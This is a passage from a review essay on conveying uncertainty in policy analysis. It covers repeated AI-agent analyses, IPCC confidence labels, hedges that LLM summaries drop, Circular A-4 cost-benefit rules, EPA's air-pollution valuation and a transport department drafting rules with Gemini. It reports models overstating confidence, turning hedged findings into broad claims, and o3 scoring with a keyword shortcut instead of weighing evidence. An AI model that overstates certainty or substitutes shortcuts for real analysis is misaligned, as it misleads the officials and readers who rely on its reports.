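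From repeated runs, the city could have learned that the estimated effect of its training program depended on the method, but not how likely each estimate was to be right. If seven of ten runs had compared participants with other job seekers and the other three had each used a different method from the table, the average estimate would be 88 euros. If seven had counted the dropouts instead, it would be 22 euros. The same evidence could therefore produce an average above or below the program's cost, depending on how many runs used each method. That number depends on the model's tendencies and the wording of the prompt, neither of which shows how good the method is.

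Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, found strong habits of this kind when AI agents studied trading in a US stock fund. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found it grew about 6% a year, while those that counted shares found it fell about 5%. Sixty of the 150 Claude agents counted shares, compared with 34 of 35 Codex agents. The middle half of the volume estimates therefore covered 10.7 percentage points with Claude and 1.7 with Codex. An agency that used only Codex would have seen far less uncertainty in the same data.

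For similar questions, 58% of human expert teams had chosen an approach based on relative changes, but all 150 agents fitted a trend line instead. Gao and Xiao note that the wording of the instructions may have encouraged this.

Seeing one another's work did not make the spread of the agents' results a better guide to uncertainty. Written reviews by other agents barely changed the spread. When the agents then read five highly rated reports, many copied the methods in them. Of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars.

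Repeated analyses of one dataset also add no new data. In *NIBench* (2026), a set of brain-imaging tasks for AI agents, Claude Opus 5.5 judged a claim supported partly because 94% of its analyses were significant. All of those analyses used the same participants, and the model's own interval for sampling error included zero. GPT-6 Astra also got an interval that included zero, and it correctly left the claim undecided.

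A collection of runs can therefore show which choices change the answer, but the share of runs that support a hypothesis is not the probability that it is true. Miao and colleagues propose a more limited use for the runs, which is to calculate an "m-value" that measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that could have been run. The m-value is twice the share of analyses with results at least as extreme in the same direction. If 20 of 1,000 analyses gave an estimate as low as the reported one or lower, the m-value would be 0.04. A low m-value may mean that someone chose the method because it gave a convenient result, but an unusual method can also be the best one.

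Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the m-value depends on which models, personas and prompts produced the comparison set. But when they replaced Claude with GPT-5.4, the human results ranked in nearly the same order by m-value, with a correlation of 0.93.

Shuffled data can help show whether an AI analyst is responding to the evidence at all. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex answer a yes-or-no question about each of eleven datasets 100 times, varying details such as column names and leading statements in the prompt. They repeated this after shuffling every column to destroy any real relationships. For five datasets, the answers leaned toward "yes" and differed clearly from those on shuffled data. For another, the average answer was a weak "yes", but the answers overlapped too much with those on shuffled data to be trusted.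 The model's stated confidence was a poor guide to how stable its conclusions were.

### Listing the choices instead

In multiverse analysis, an older method, researchers list the defensible options at each step, run every combination and show all the results. This avoids counting how often analysts choose each option. An analysis of the training program might allow two comparison groups, three sets of adjustments and two ways to treat dropouts, which gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 analyses.

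Gao and Xiao automated this process. One agent lists the options, another removes invalid ones before anyone sees a result, and others run and check the remaining combinations. The median cost across ten published studies was $56. Depending on the study, between zero and 78% of the analyses found a statistically significant result in the published direction.

Running each combination once still weights the options. If the city's list had three similar ways to adjust for age, nearly the same method would be counted three times. Gao and Xiao recognize this problem, and also that an option nobody lists has no effect on the result. Balaji and colleagues cite the criticism that a multiverse of unjustified options can become an analytic "black hole". An analyst could make a solid result look doubtful by adding enough poor methods to the list.

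Many choices in a policy analysis come before any data work. The flood-prone town, for example, has to decide whether a barrier should protect every home equally or favor the poorest district. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to such choices about framing, assumptions and values. In its system, a language model identifies the choices behind an open question, and the user can see the alternatives and how they change the answer. The 15 people who tried it, on philosophy, poetry and guidelines for AI behavior, said it helped them see what an answer depended on. The study did not test whether it led to better decisions.

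### Errors that repeated runs share

Repeated runs reveal a mistake only if some of them avoid it. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) looked for shared mistakes by asking four models about 40 published policy studies, including some with counter-intuitive results. One study found that fining parents for collecting their children late from daycare made more of them late. The models had to say what effect each policy had, without analyzing any data. Each model answered every question ten times with each of five prompts.

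For 26 of the studies, the models had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change. Overall, they were about as accurate on counter-intuitive results (69%) as on obvious ones (68%). Prompting for step-by-step reasoning instead of asking a plain question raised accuracy by 27 percentage points on obvious results but by only 14 on counter-intuitive ones. The comparison is rough because only eight of the 26 results were counter-intuitive and human judges often disagreed about which results belonged in that group.

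Taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy on the counter-intuitive results only from 69% to 72%, because a model that got a question wrong usually gave the same wrong answer again. Matching answers were therefore weak evidence that they were correct, as with the correlated forecasts of similar models. On the daycare study, 39% of all answers were correct.

Changing the prompt mattered more than repeating the analysis. Telling the models that they were experienced econometricians lowered their accuracy on the 26 studies from 72% to 53%, largely because they answered "no significant change" too often. Mentioning a made-up consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect lowered accuracy to 34%.

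Comparing models was also more useful than asking the same model repeatedly. On the counter-intuitive results, GPT-4.1 was right 43% of the time and GPT-5.2 94.5%. Asking GPT-4.1 ten more times would rarely have exposed its mistakes, while asking GPT-5.2 once often would have.

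## Confidence labels in climate reports and AI summaries of research

An agency that has gathered several estimates must still describe them to its readers, often in a sentence or two. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a standard vocabulary for this. It labels thousands of findings in its reports by how well supported each one is, and researchers have used these labels to test whether language models can judge the strength of evidence.

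### Likelihood and confidence

IPCC authors follow rules from Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. The rules separate likelihood, which is the probability of an outcome, from confidence, which depends on the evidence for a finding and on how far experts agree about it. Each likelihood term covers a range:

| Term | Probability |
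|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely".

To assign a confidence level, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then choose one of five levels from very low to very high. No formula links the ratings to the level, although more evidence and more agreement should generally raise it. Confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically", so "high confidence" does not mean 80% or any other number. The previous version of the guidance, however, attached numbers to the same five terms.

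*Climate Change 2021*, an IPCC report on physical science, uses both the likelihood and confidence scales in one sentence. The report states that it is "virtually certain" that hot extremes have become more frequent and more intense across most land regions since the 1950s, with "high confidence" that human-caused climate change is the main driver.

Authors can leave out the confidence level beside a likelihood only if confidence is high or very high. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should say so without assigning a confidence level. They also should not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. Yang and colleagues draw the same distinction between indifference and ignorance.

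Under these rules, the two transport briefings that both gave a 10% probability would look different. The ferry briefing would describe an accident as "very unlikely", with robust evidence and high agreement. The briefing on the new ship would report limited evidence and low agreement, which would show readers that its 10% is not an established figure.

### One word for three estimates

The likelihood terms can also hide disagreements that affect a decision. The three experts in the flood-barrier decision put the chance of a flood at 2%, 4% and 30%, all of which count as "unlikely". The experts could therefore all call a flood "unlikely" while disagreeing about whether the chance is above the 10% at which the barrier pays for itself. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend giving a numerical range or a full distribution instead of a term when there is enough information.

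Their guidance also cites evidence that readers interpret a term differently depending on how serious the consequences are. They may take "unlikely" to mean one probability for a flood and another for a rainy afternoon.

The scales can confuse authors too. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* (2020) noted that the IPCC had not updated the framework since 2010, even though critics had found that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear.

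### Restoring a hidden label

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models could tell how much confidence IPCC authors had expressed in a finding. Their dataset, ClimateX, contains 8,094 sentences from the IPCC's sixth assessment, each originally ending with a confidence label. The researchers hid the labels on a test set of 300 sentences and asked models to choose between low, medium, high and very high. They left out "very low" because it hardly ever appears in the final reports. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

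| Who or what chose the label | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |
| Small classifier trained on the other ClimateX sentences | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.7% |
| Three non-experts | 36.2% |

With 300 sentences, each model's score has a margin of error of five or six percentage points, so the small classifier's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro may be due to chance. No climate scientists took the test, so it is hard to know what a good score would be.

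Most of the models overstated confidence. On a scale from 0 for "low" to 3 for "very high", GPT-4o's labels were too high by an average of 0.28, Llama 3 70B's by 0.44, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only 0.07. The models overstated confidence mainly in findings labeled "low" or "medium". Part of that pattern is unavoidable, because a model can't rate a "low" finding too low or a "very high" finding too high. The average across all the findings is better evidence of a bias.

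More reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 41.7% of the time without reasoning and 45.0% with a limit of 192 reasoning tokens. Its accuracy fell to 35.7% with a limit of 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. Its overstatement of confidence grew from 6% to 21% as the limit rose from zero to 384 tokens. The researchers found a similar problem when they asked the model how strongly a UN cancer agency had linked substances and exposures to cancer. Accuracy dropped from 66.9% to 62.4% when the model reasoned before answering.

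Lacombe and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes models overconfident, but their evidence comes from one 2025 model, and the largest drop is the difference between the best and worst of many settings. Hobor and colleagues found no consistent effect of reasoning on numerical ranges.

### Clues in the wording

A model can restore some of the labels from the wording of the sentences alone. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 all 300 sentences at once, it eventually wrote a short program that assigned "high" to sentences containing "very likely", "medium" to those with "suggest" and "low" to those with "unlikely". The program chose the correct label 40.7% of the time, more often than the three non-experts.

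The program mixes up two scales that the IPCC tries to keep apart, confidence and likelihood. For example, scientists can have very high confidence that something is unlikely. The rule still worked fairly well on these sentences, so a score of 40% or even 50% does not show that a model has weighed the evidence. The small trained classifier may also have learned which phrases usually go with which label.

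The 89.3% with web search is even harder to interpret, because a model could have found the answer by searching for the sentence. The IPCC's reports are online, with the label printed directly after each sentence, and Lacombe and colleagues do not describe blocking those pages. The result may therefore be weak evidence for their view that models need better access to evidence, not more time to reason. Finding a published label is useful when one exists, but an analyst with a new finding would have no label to look up.

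Models may also have learned the labels in training, as the researchers acknowledge. The next assessment will allow a cleaner test. Experts could review the first draft of its physical science volume between 10 August and 2 October 2026 (IPCC, 2026). After the final version comes out, researchers could give its sentences to models trained earlier, with web search turned off.

### Summaries that go beyond the research

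Choosing a label is easier to score than writing a summary, but officials are more likely to ask for the summary. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways in which a summary can make a broader claim than its source:

- It drops a quantity or a limit, so that a result about certain patients becomes a statement about patients in general.
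- It changes the past tense to the present, so that "lowered the risk" becomes "lowers the risk".
- It turns a description into a recommendation.

One original abstract concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The published version of the study quotes the summary by Llama 3.3 70B, which called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. The summary omitted the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, all of which a reader would need to judge how far the result applies to a particular patient.

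Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many of the models' summaries did, first after a plain request and then after a request that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies:

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

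Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies made the models more likely to produce them, much as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, worked better. Reducing it from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

The researchers also compared three models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The experts did better, as the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries.

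These figures do not measure how often a summary would mislead someone. One study of coffee drinkers found that caffeine "did not result in" significantly more of one kind of irregular heartbeat. GPT-3.5 wrote that the results "suggest" that coffee "does not significantly increase" such heartbeats. This counts as a broader claim because it changes the past tense to the present, even though it adds a hedge. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the evidence justified the broader claims, and the newest models they tested date from early 2025.

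### Lost hedges in medical notes

Du, Lu and Qu (2026) measure hedges directly in a newer test, *Possible or Definite?*. They collected 1,200 clinical documents and marked 9,184 places where the wording showed how certain the writer was about a condition, as in "possible pneumonia". They asked three models, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, to summarize the documents for other clinicians and to rewrite them for patients.

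The models often left conditions out. When they mentioned a condition, they kept the original level of certainty only 34% to 46% of the time. In 38% to 45% of cases they removed the qualifier, so "possible pneumonia" became "pneumonia". They made a statement less certain in only about 2% of cases.

The models did better when instructed to preserve hedged statements, keeping the original level 56% to 63% of the time in summaries for clinicians and 43% to 48% of the time in versions for patients. This instruction was specific to the problem, unlike the general request for accuracy that backfired in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) uses an even more specific prompt, with instructions to write "may be associated with" rather than "causes" and to preserve sample sizes and confidence intervals.

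Failure to recognize hedges does not seem to be why the models drop them. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash a short passage and asked how certain the writer was, it chose the correct level from five options 78% of the time.

The scores are approximate. A program found the qualifiers by searching for listed phrases, and human reviewers judged 82% of a sample correct. More than a third of the marked statements also included a definite report that a condition was absent, so the results don't measure doubt alone. The results show the direction of the errors more clearly than their exact rate.

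Policy documents often go through several rewrites, from a paper to a summary to a minister's briefing. If each rewrite kept 60% of the hedges in the previous version, about 22% of the original hedges would remain after three rewrites.

Scientific papers themselves may now contain fewer hedges. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may", "possibly" and "suggest" became 23% less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use. This is consistent with models removing hedges from researchers' drafts, but writing habits may have changed for other reasons.

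### A benchmark for policy briefs

*Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on turning scientific papers into policy briefs and compared the models' work with 85 briefs written by the papers' own authors. The benchmark's 18 tasks include putting sentences in order, summarizing findings, writing a full brief and checking claims against a paper.

None of the 18 tasks is devoted to uncertainty. The benchmark's description says that writers have to understand a paper's caveats, but the task that sorts sentences by type has no category for them, only policy problems, findings, methods, policy implications and "none". The claim-checking tasks could catch a statement that goes beyond the evidence, but a model could do well on most of the others while leaving out a paper's uncertainties.

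Wu and colleagues name four common failures: missing content, invented claims, an unsuitable tone, and vague or weakly supported recommendations. A model that learns to avoid vague recommendations may make firmer ones than the evidence supports, unless a separate check rewards it for keeping caveats. Wu and colleagues also had OpenAI's o3 revise their 639 training briefs to bring the tone and structure closer to expert writing. Du and colleagues' results suggest checking whether such revision removes hedges, since models trained on the revised briefs would then learn to omit them.

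### How readers respond to a model's confidence

A summary that keeps its qualifiers still has to influence how certain the reader feels. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), people answered yes-or-no reasoning questions and stated how likely they were to be right. They then saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and some also saw how confident the model was, before they could revise their own answers.

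Before seeing a model's answer, people got 66% of the questions right but expected to get 70%, so they were overconfident by about 4 percentage points. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points, but it also made them more overconfident, by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's confidence. Showing the model's confidence did not significantly improve their accuracy.

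People who had been unsure of their own answers changed the most. These models usually stated confidence above 90%, so an answer with 80% to 90% confidence should have been a mild warning. But such answers made people more overconfident without making them more accurate.

The models overestimated their own accuracy, so participants were responding to misleading figures, and well-calibrated ones might have helped them. The experiment therefore does not show that stating confidence is harmful in general. It also stated confidence as a single percentage, so it did not test how people would respond to a range or to a description of the evidence.

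### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Officials may worry that readers will dismiss a hedged finding. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people, more than half of them with graduate degrees, to rate one-sentence research conclusions. They also collected 100 sets of ratings from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek. Each conclusion appeared as a general statement ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, or with "might" or "the study suggests".

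Across all of these ratings, hedged conclusions scored 0.14 points lower for credibility than general statements on a five-point scale, and past-tense conclusions scored 0.05 points higher. Both differences are small. A lower rating for a hedged claim does not show that readers trust the writer less, and it may be the right response, since a hedge is supposed to make readers less sure of the claim.

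When the researchers asked directly how to report a typical result, 64% of the people chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the general statement. Many of them found "might" too vague. ChatGPT-5 chose the general statement in 52% of its answers, often because that wording sounded confident and was easy for non-experts to use. A model that favors general statements could remove wording that most of its readers would rather keep.

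Other evidence is more favorable to stating uncertainty. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty by AI systems increased people's trust, satisfaction and accuracy. Reliability is important, given the results when Sun and colleagues showed people inflated confidence figures.

### Words or numbers

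Tao and colleagues prefer words because people rarely ask a chatbot for a percentage, and hedges such as "probably" fit naturally into answers. Readers also tend to understand a hedge as a range, which suits an estimate that is itself uncertain. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that various phrases could express. The ranges averaged 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language.

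The same flexibility makes words hard to compare across languages. In Terranova and colleagues' study, Italian and Hindi speakers gave relatively high values to the least certain phrases, while Japanese speakers gave relatively low values to the most certain ones. Each language had its own set of phrases, which may account for part of the difference. A translated briefing could still express more or less doubt than the original.

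Even within English, two scales can define the same term differently. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained small models to choose hedges from a table based on studies of how people use them. In the table, "likely" means 55–70% and "very likely" means 80–90%, whereas the IPCC uses "likely" for at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. If one of these models summarized a climate report, its "very likely" would mean a lower probability than the report's.

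Before this training, the models' hedges were almost unrelated to how consistently they gave the same answer. The hedges scored 0.52 or 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Asking the models to express uncertainty raised the score only to between 0.55 and 0.59, while the better of two training methods raised it to between 0.71 and 0.79. A high score doesn't mean the answers are correct, because a model can consistently give the same wrong answer.

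Whether models' verbal hedges or stated percentages are more accurate depends on the test. Terranova and colleagues found that on multiple-choice questions, the percentages were the worst calibrated of four measures, which included verbal hedges. In Tao and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini's hedges were better calibrated than its percentages on two of three question sets, provided that the prompt included an instruction to hedge when unsure. On those two sets, however, its percentages better separated right answers from wrong ones.

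Numbers are better for making a decision because a reader can compare them with a threshold, while words are better for describing the evidence. A briefing for the flood-prone town could use both: "A flood is unlikely. Three experts put the chance at 2%, 4% and 30%, with limited evidence and low agreement."

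## Cost-benefit analysis in US rule-making

US federal agencies have less freedom in how they describe uncertainty than the flood-prone town's analysts, who could use any form they liked. Before issuing a major rule, an agency normally publishes a regulatory impact analysis comparing the rule's costs and benefits. White House guidance covers how that analysis should treat uncertainty. The US Department of Transportation now plans to draft rules with a language model, so this guidance could serve as a standard for what the model writes.

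### What Circular A-4 asks for

Executive Order 12866, from 1993, requires agencies to assess the costs and benefits of significant rules, including effects that are hard to quantify. In a typical analysis, the agency explains why the government should act, describes what would happen without the rule, and compares several versions of it. Unless a law requires otherwise, the agency should choose the version with the greatest net benefits (benefits minus costs).

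The detailed instructions are in Circular A-4, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026) quotes the circular's main requirement on uncertainty, that estimates "reflect the full probability distribution of potential consequences". Where possible, agencies should give upper and lower estimates as well as a central one.

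The 2003 version of the circular describes three levels of uncertainty analysis. An agency can discuss the main uncertainties in words, or it can run sensitivity tests, in which it changes an assumption and recalculates the result. For rules with annual economic effects of $1 billion or more, it should carry out a formal quantitative analysis, for example by simulation. The circular mentions Delphi studies as one source of the probabilities for this analysis. If a few studies strongly disagree and nobody can say how likely each is to be right, the agency may present separate scenarios without probabilities, which in the flood-barrier example would mean keeping the experts' estimates apart.

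### The 2023 revision and the return to 2003

OMB (2023) replaced the 2003 circular with a new version in November 2023. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), the new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 but to most final rules only from 1 January 2025. On 31 January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (The White House, 2025), directing the budget director to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one. Agencies have since gone back to the 2003 text. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for example, cited it in an analysis from January 2026.

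The change matters most for benefits that arrive late. Analysts convert future sums into present values with a discount rate, r:

present value = amount / (1 + r)^years

The 2003 circular asks for results at discount rates of 3% and 7%. The lower rate approximates the rate at which people trade present for future consumption, and the higher approximates the pre-tax return on private investment. The 2023 version had a default rate of 2%, as *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* reports. A benefit of $100 million in 30 years is worth $55 million today at 2%, $41 million at 3% and $13 million at 7%.

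### One rule, two studies and two discount rates

A hypothetical rule requires ports to replace their diesel cranes, at a cost of $100 million now. For the next 30 years, the new cranes save $3 million a year in fuel and reduce air pollution. One study estimates the health benefit of the cleaner air at $1 million a year, and another estimates it at $7 million.

To get the present value of a yearly benefit, the analyst multiplies it by (1 − (1 + r)^−30) / r, which is 19.6 at a discount rate of 3% and 12.4 at 7%. If the second study is right and the rate is 3%, the net benefit is 19.6 × (3 + 7) − 100 = $96 million. The table gives the other results, in millions of dollars:

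| Yearly health benefit | Net benefit at 3% | Net benefit at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | −41 | −63 |
| $1 million (first study) | −22 | −50 |
| $4 million (average of the studies) | +37 | −13 |
| $7 million (second study) | +96 | +24 |

The two studies and two discount rates give four cases, with an average net benefit of $12 million. An official who saw only that figure would probably approve the rule without learning that its costs exceed its benefits in two of the four cases. The average also means little here. The choice between 3% and 7% depends partly on what society gives up to pay for the rule, so weighting the two rates equally does not produce an expected value.

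Averaging only the studies could also mislead the official into thinking that the result depends entirely on the discount rate. In the row for $4 million, the net benefit is positive at 3% and negative at 7%. But the rule fails at both rates if the first study is right and passes at both if the second is right. The discount rate decides the result only if the true health benefit is between about $2.1 million and $5.1 million a year.

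The official can also work out whether more research is worthwhile. If each study is equally likely to be right, finding out which one is right before deciding is worth up to $10.8 million at a 3% discount rate and $12.0 million at 7%, ignoring the cost of delay. Officials who disagree about the discount rate, and so about what to do today, could still agree to pay for the same health study.

A language model asked for "the net benefit" could return any of these numbers without making an arithmetic mistake. Repeated runs might return several of them, just as AI analysts got different results from the same data when they chose different methods.

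### Two ways to lose the health benefits of cleaner air

EPA's recent treatment of fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometers across, shows two ways human analysts can fail to convey uncertainty. They can publish a single figure that looks more certain than it is, or they can leave an uncertain benefit out of the total.

In 2024, EPA tightened its annual standard for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter of air. Hubbell and Krupnick quote the opening of the press release, where EPA said the standard would prevent "up to 4,500 premature deaths" and yield up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032. The opening gave no lower figure for either estimate.

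In January 2026, by contrast, EPA announced in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) that it would stop putting a dollar value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone until it was "confident enough in the modeling", though it would still count the tons of emissions. The analysis accompanied new limits on nitrogen oxides from gas turbines, which are used mainly to generate electricity. Nitrogen oxides help form both fine particles and ozone.

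The agency gave several reasons. It argued that its earlier point estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It had often multiplied emissions by a national average benefit per ton, even though the harm from a ton depends on the weather, local air chemistry and how many people live nearby. It also considers the health effects more uncertain where the air already meets national standards, and may treat pollution above and below those standards separately in future.

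The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reports, citing an internal email, that the new approach will apply to all proposals from EPA's air office, including the repeal of limits on greenhouse gases from power plants.

### The critics' reply

Hubbell and Krupnick work at Resources for the Future, a research institution in Washington. Hubbell led the EPA team that built the agency's software for estimating these benefits, so he is defending methods he helped develop. They accept that the estimates are uncertain but say EPA has reported this uncertainty for decades. Its software produces distributions for the number of illnesses and deaths and for their dollar value. In the 2000s, EPA and OMB also ran an expert elicitation on how strongly fine particles affect death rates, and dozens of later analyses used the results.

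EPA also gave two estimates of deaths from fine particles, each based on a different study. It told readers not to average them, because nobody knew how likely each was to be right. The 2003 circular allows this approach when studies conflict. In the crane example, the same approach would have kept the two rows separate.

Hubbell and Krupnick reply that a national standard is a policy decision and does not mark a level below which pollution is harmless. Expert reviews have mostly supported a straight-line relationship between fine particles and deaths, with no safe threshold. Hubbell and Krupnick acknowledge that the shape is less certain below about 8 micrograms per cubic meter.

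They also object that EPA applied its doubts to only one side of the comparison. The agency still put a dollar value on the rule's costs and savings, and discussed the uncertainty in its cost estimates in a few lines.

However, their abstract overstates the change. It describes EPA as no longer quantifying or monetizing human health benefits in general, while EPA's text covers only the dollar value of two pollutants.

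EPA is right that a single national figure per ton can hide a lot. But its analysis criticizes past point estimates for appearing "instead of just ranges or only quantifying emissions". The first of the two alternatives EPA names, reporting ranges, would have kept the health benefits in the comparison.

### What EPA's own figures can still show

The turbine rule tightens the limits for some turbines and loosens them for certain large, efficient ones that run less than 45% of the time. EPA did not know how many of these efficient turbines companies would build, so it assumed two to four every five years. Under that assumption, the whole rule saves companies between $34 million and $87 million at a 3% discount rate.

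EPA's yearly emission figures for 2027 to 2032 add up to a 765-ton cut in nitrogen oxides under the rule with two efficient turbines every five years, but a 220-ton increase with four. The four-turbine case also has the largest savings, so a reader who looks only at the dollar figures would consider it the best.

The dollar figures also cover different periods. They include 30 years of fuel savings for each efficient turbine but count costs only up to 2032 for turbines with tighter limits. EPA acknowledges that its method leaves out later operating costs and emission cuts.

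Circular A-4 suggests a way to deal with a benefit or harm that an agency cannot value, which is to calculate how large it would have to be to change the decision. EPA's figures are detailed enough to do this for the looser limit. On the lower assumption, the efficient turbines built in an average year have these effects, at a 3% discount rate:

- They cost $3.9 million more to build than less efficient ones.
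- They save fuel worth $14.3 million over 30 years.
- They emit 47 more tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

The net saving is $10.4 million. If a ton does the same harm whenever it is emitted, the saving disappears once that harm reaches about $11,300 per ton. At a 7% discount rate, the break-even point is about $8,800 per ton. Building twice as many turbines would not change either figure, because the savings and the emissions would both double.

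An official could then ask whether a ton does more or less than roughly $10,000 of harm. That is easier to judge than the exact amount of harm, and the answer could differ between a turbine near a city and one in a desert.

Four environmental groups (Clean Air Task Force, Environmental Defense Fund, Natural Resources Defense Council and Sierra Club) petitioned EPA to reconsider the turbine rule. In November, Farber (2026) used the phrase "a house of cards" in *Phantom Deregulatory Savings* to describe the savings that EPA claims from repealing major environmental rules.

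### Drafting rules with Gemini

In January 2026, the news organization ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to write regulations. The report drew on department records and interviews with six employees. Federal agencies already used AI to translate documents, analyze data and sort public comments, but using it to draft rules was new.

More than 100 employees attended a demonstration of Gemini in December 2025. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed keywords into Gemini, which produced something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency explains a planned rule and invites comments. One employee recalled that the actual text of the regulation seemed to be missing. The presenter said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work and that staff would catch its errors.

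Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told a later meeting that getting a draft out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. According to the meeting notes, he also said, "We want good enough." He wanted a rule to go from idea to complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days.

Some staff were alarmed because the department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules. Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law, thought the tools were worth trying, but with a lot of skepticism. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in a year, including more than 100 lawyers, which left fewer people to check the drafts.

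By January, the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule but had not yet published it. ProPublica does not describe an AI-written cost-benefit analysis in that rule or at the demonstration. The quality of a notice drafted by Gemini does not show whether it can handle uncertainty about costs and benefits.

The schedule could affect how much uncertainty an analysis includes. SaferAI's human panel spent about twice as long on one scenario as Zerzan wanted a whole draft to take, so a department in a hurry would have a strong reason to use simulated experts or skip the elicitation.

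Miao and colleagues' test with human reviewers suggests that proofreading may not catch the problem either. Reviewers can spot an incorrect paragraph more easily than a missing range.

### The department's April 2026 procedures

In April, the Department of Transportation (2026) published a rule on its rule-making procedures, and it took effect on 27 May. The department must assess the costs and benefits of each new regulation, unless the expected impact is minimal or a safety need is too urgent to wait. If a regulation imposes costs, the department has to show that the benefits outweigh them or explain why it is going ahead anyway.

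Analysts must quantify effects where practicable and follow Circular A-4, so the circular's requirements on uncertainty apply however the department drafts the text. The sentence requiring quantification mentions only "costs and cost savings", so the instructions for quantifying benefits come from the circular. For rules that remove regulations, analysts must estimate the savings or explain in detail why they haven't.

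Some commenters worried that officials could avoid the analysis by saying that no data existed. The department responded that it should commission studies for discretionary rules when data are missing, unless safety requires immediate action. This approach to uncertainty differs from EPA's and is closer to paying for the health study in the crane example.

The department also defended putting a dollar value on lives saved. Economists base this value on what people pay to reduce small risks. In Hubbell and Krupnick's example, if people pay an average of $10 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, each death prevented is valued at $1 million. EPA lists this valuation among its uncertainties too, but many of its objections concern how much harm the pollution does.

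A rule that is likely to cost the economy at least $100 million a year normally needs an additional public notice and at least 60 days for comments. At $500 million, the minimum comment period rises to 90 days. The thresholds don't account for benefits, and a rule's range of plausible costs can easily include one of them. If that range is $60 million to $150 million and an analyst reports only "$90 million", the rule may avoid the additional notice and the 60-day minimum.

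When the department proposes a rule, the procedures require it to publish the material information it relied on, including data, studies and models, unless that information is legally protected. The disclosure provision does not mention AI, but if a cost estimate came from a language model, the public would have good grounds to ask for the prompts and the separate answers behind it.

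## How to test whether uncertainty reaches the recommendation

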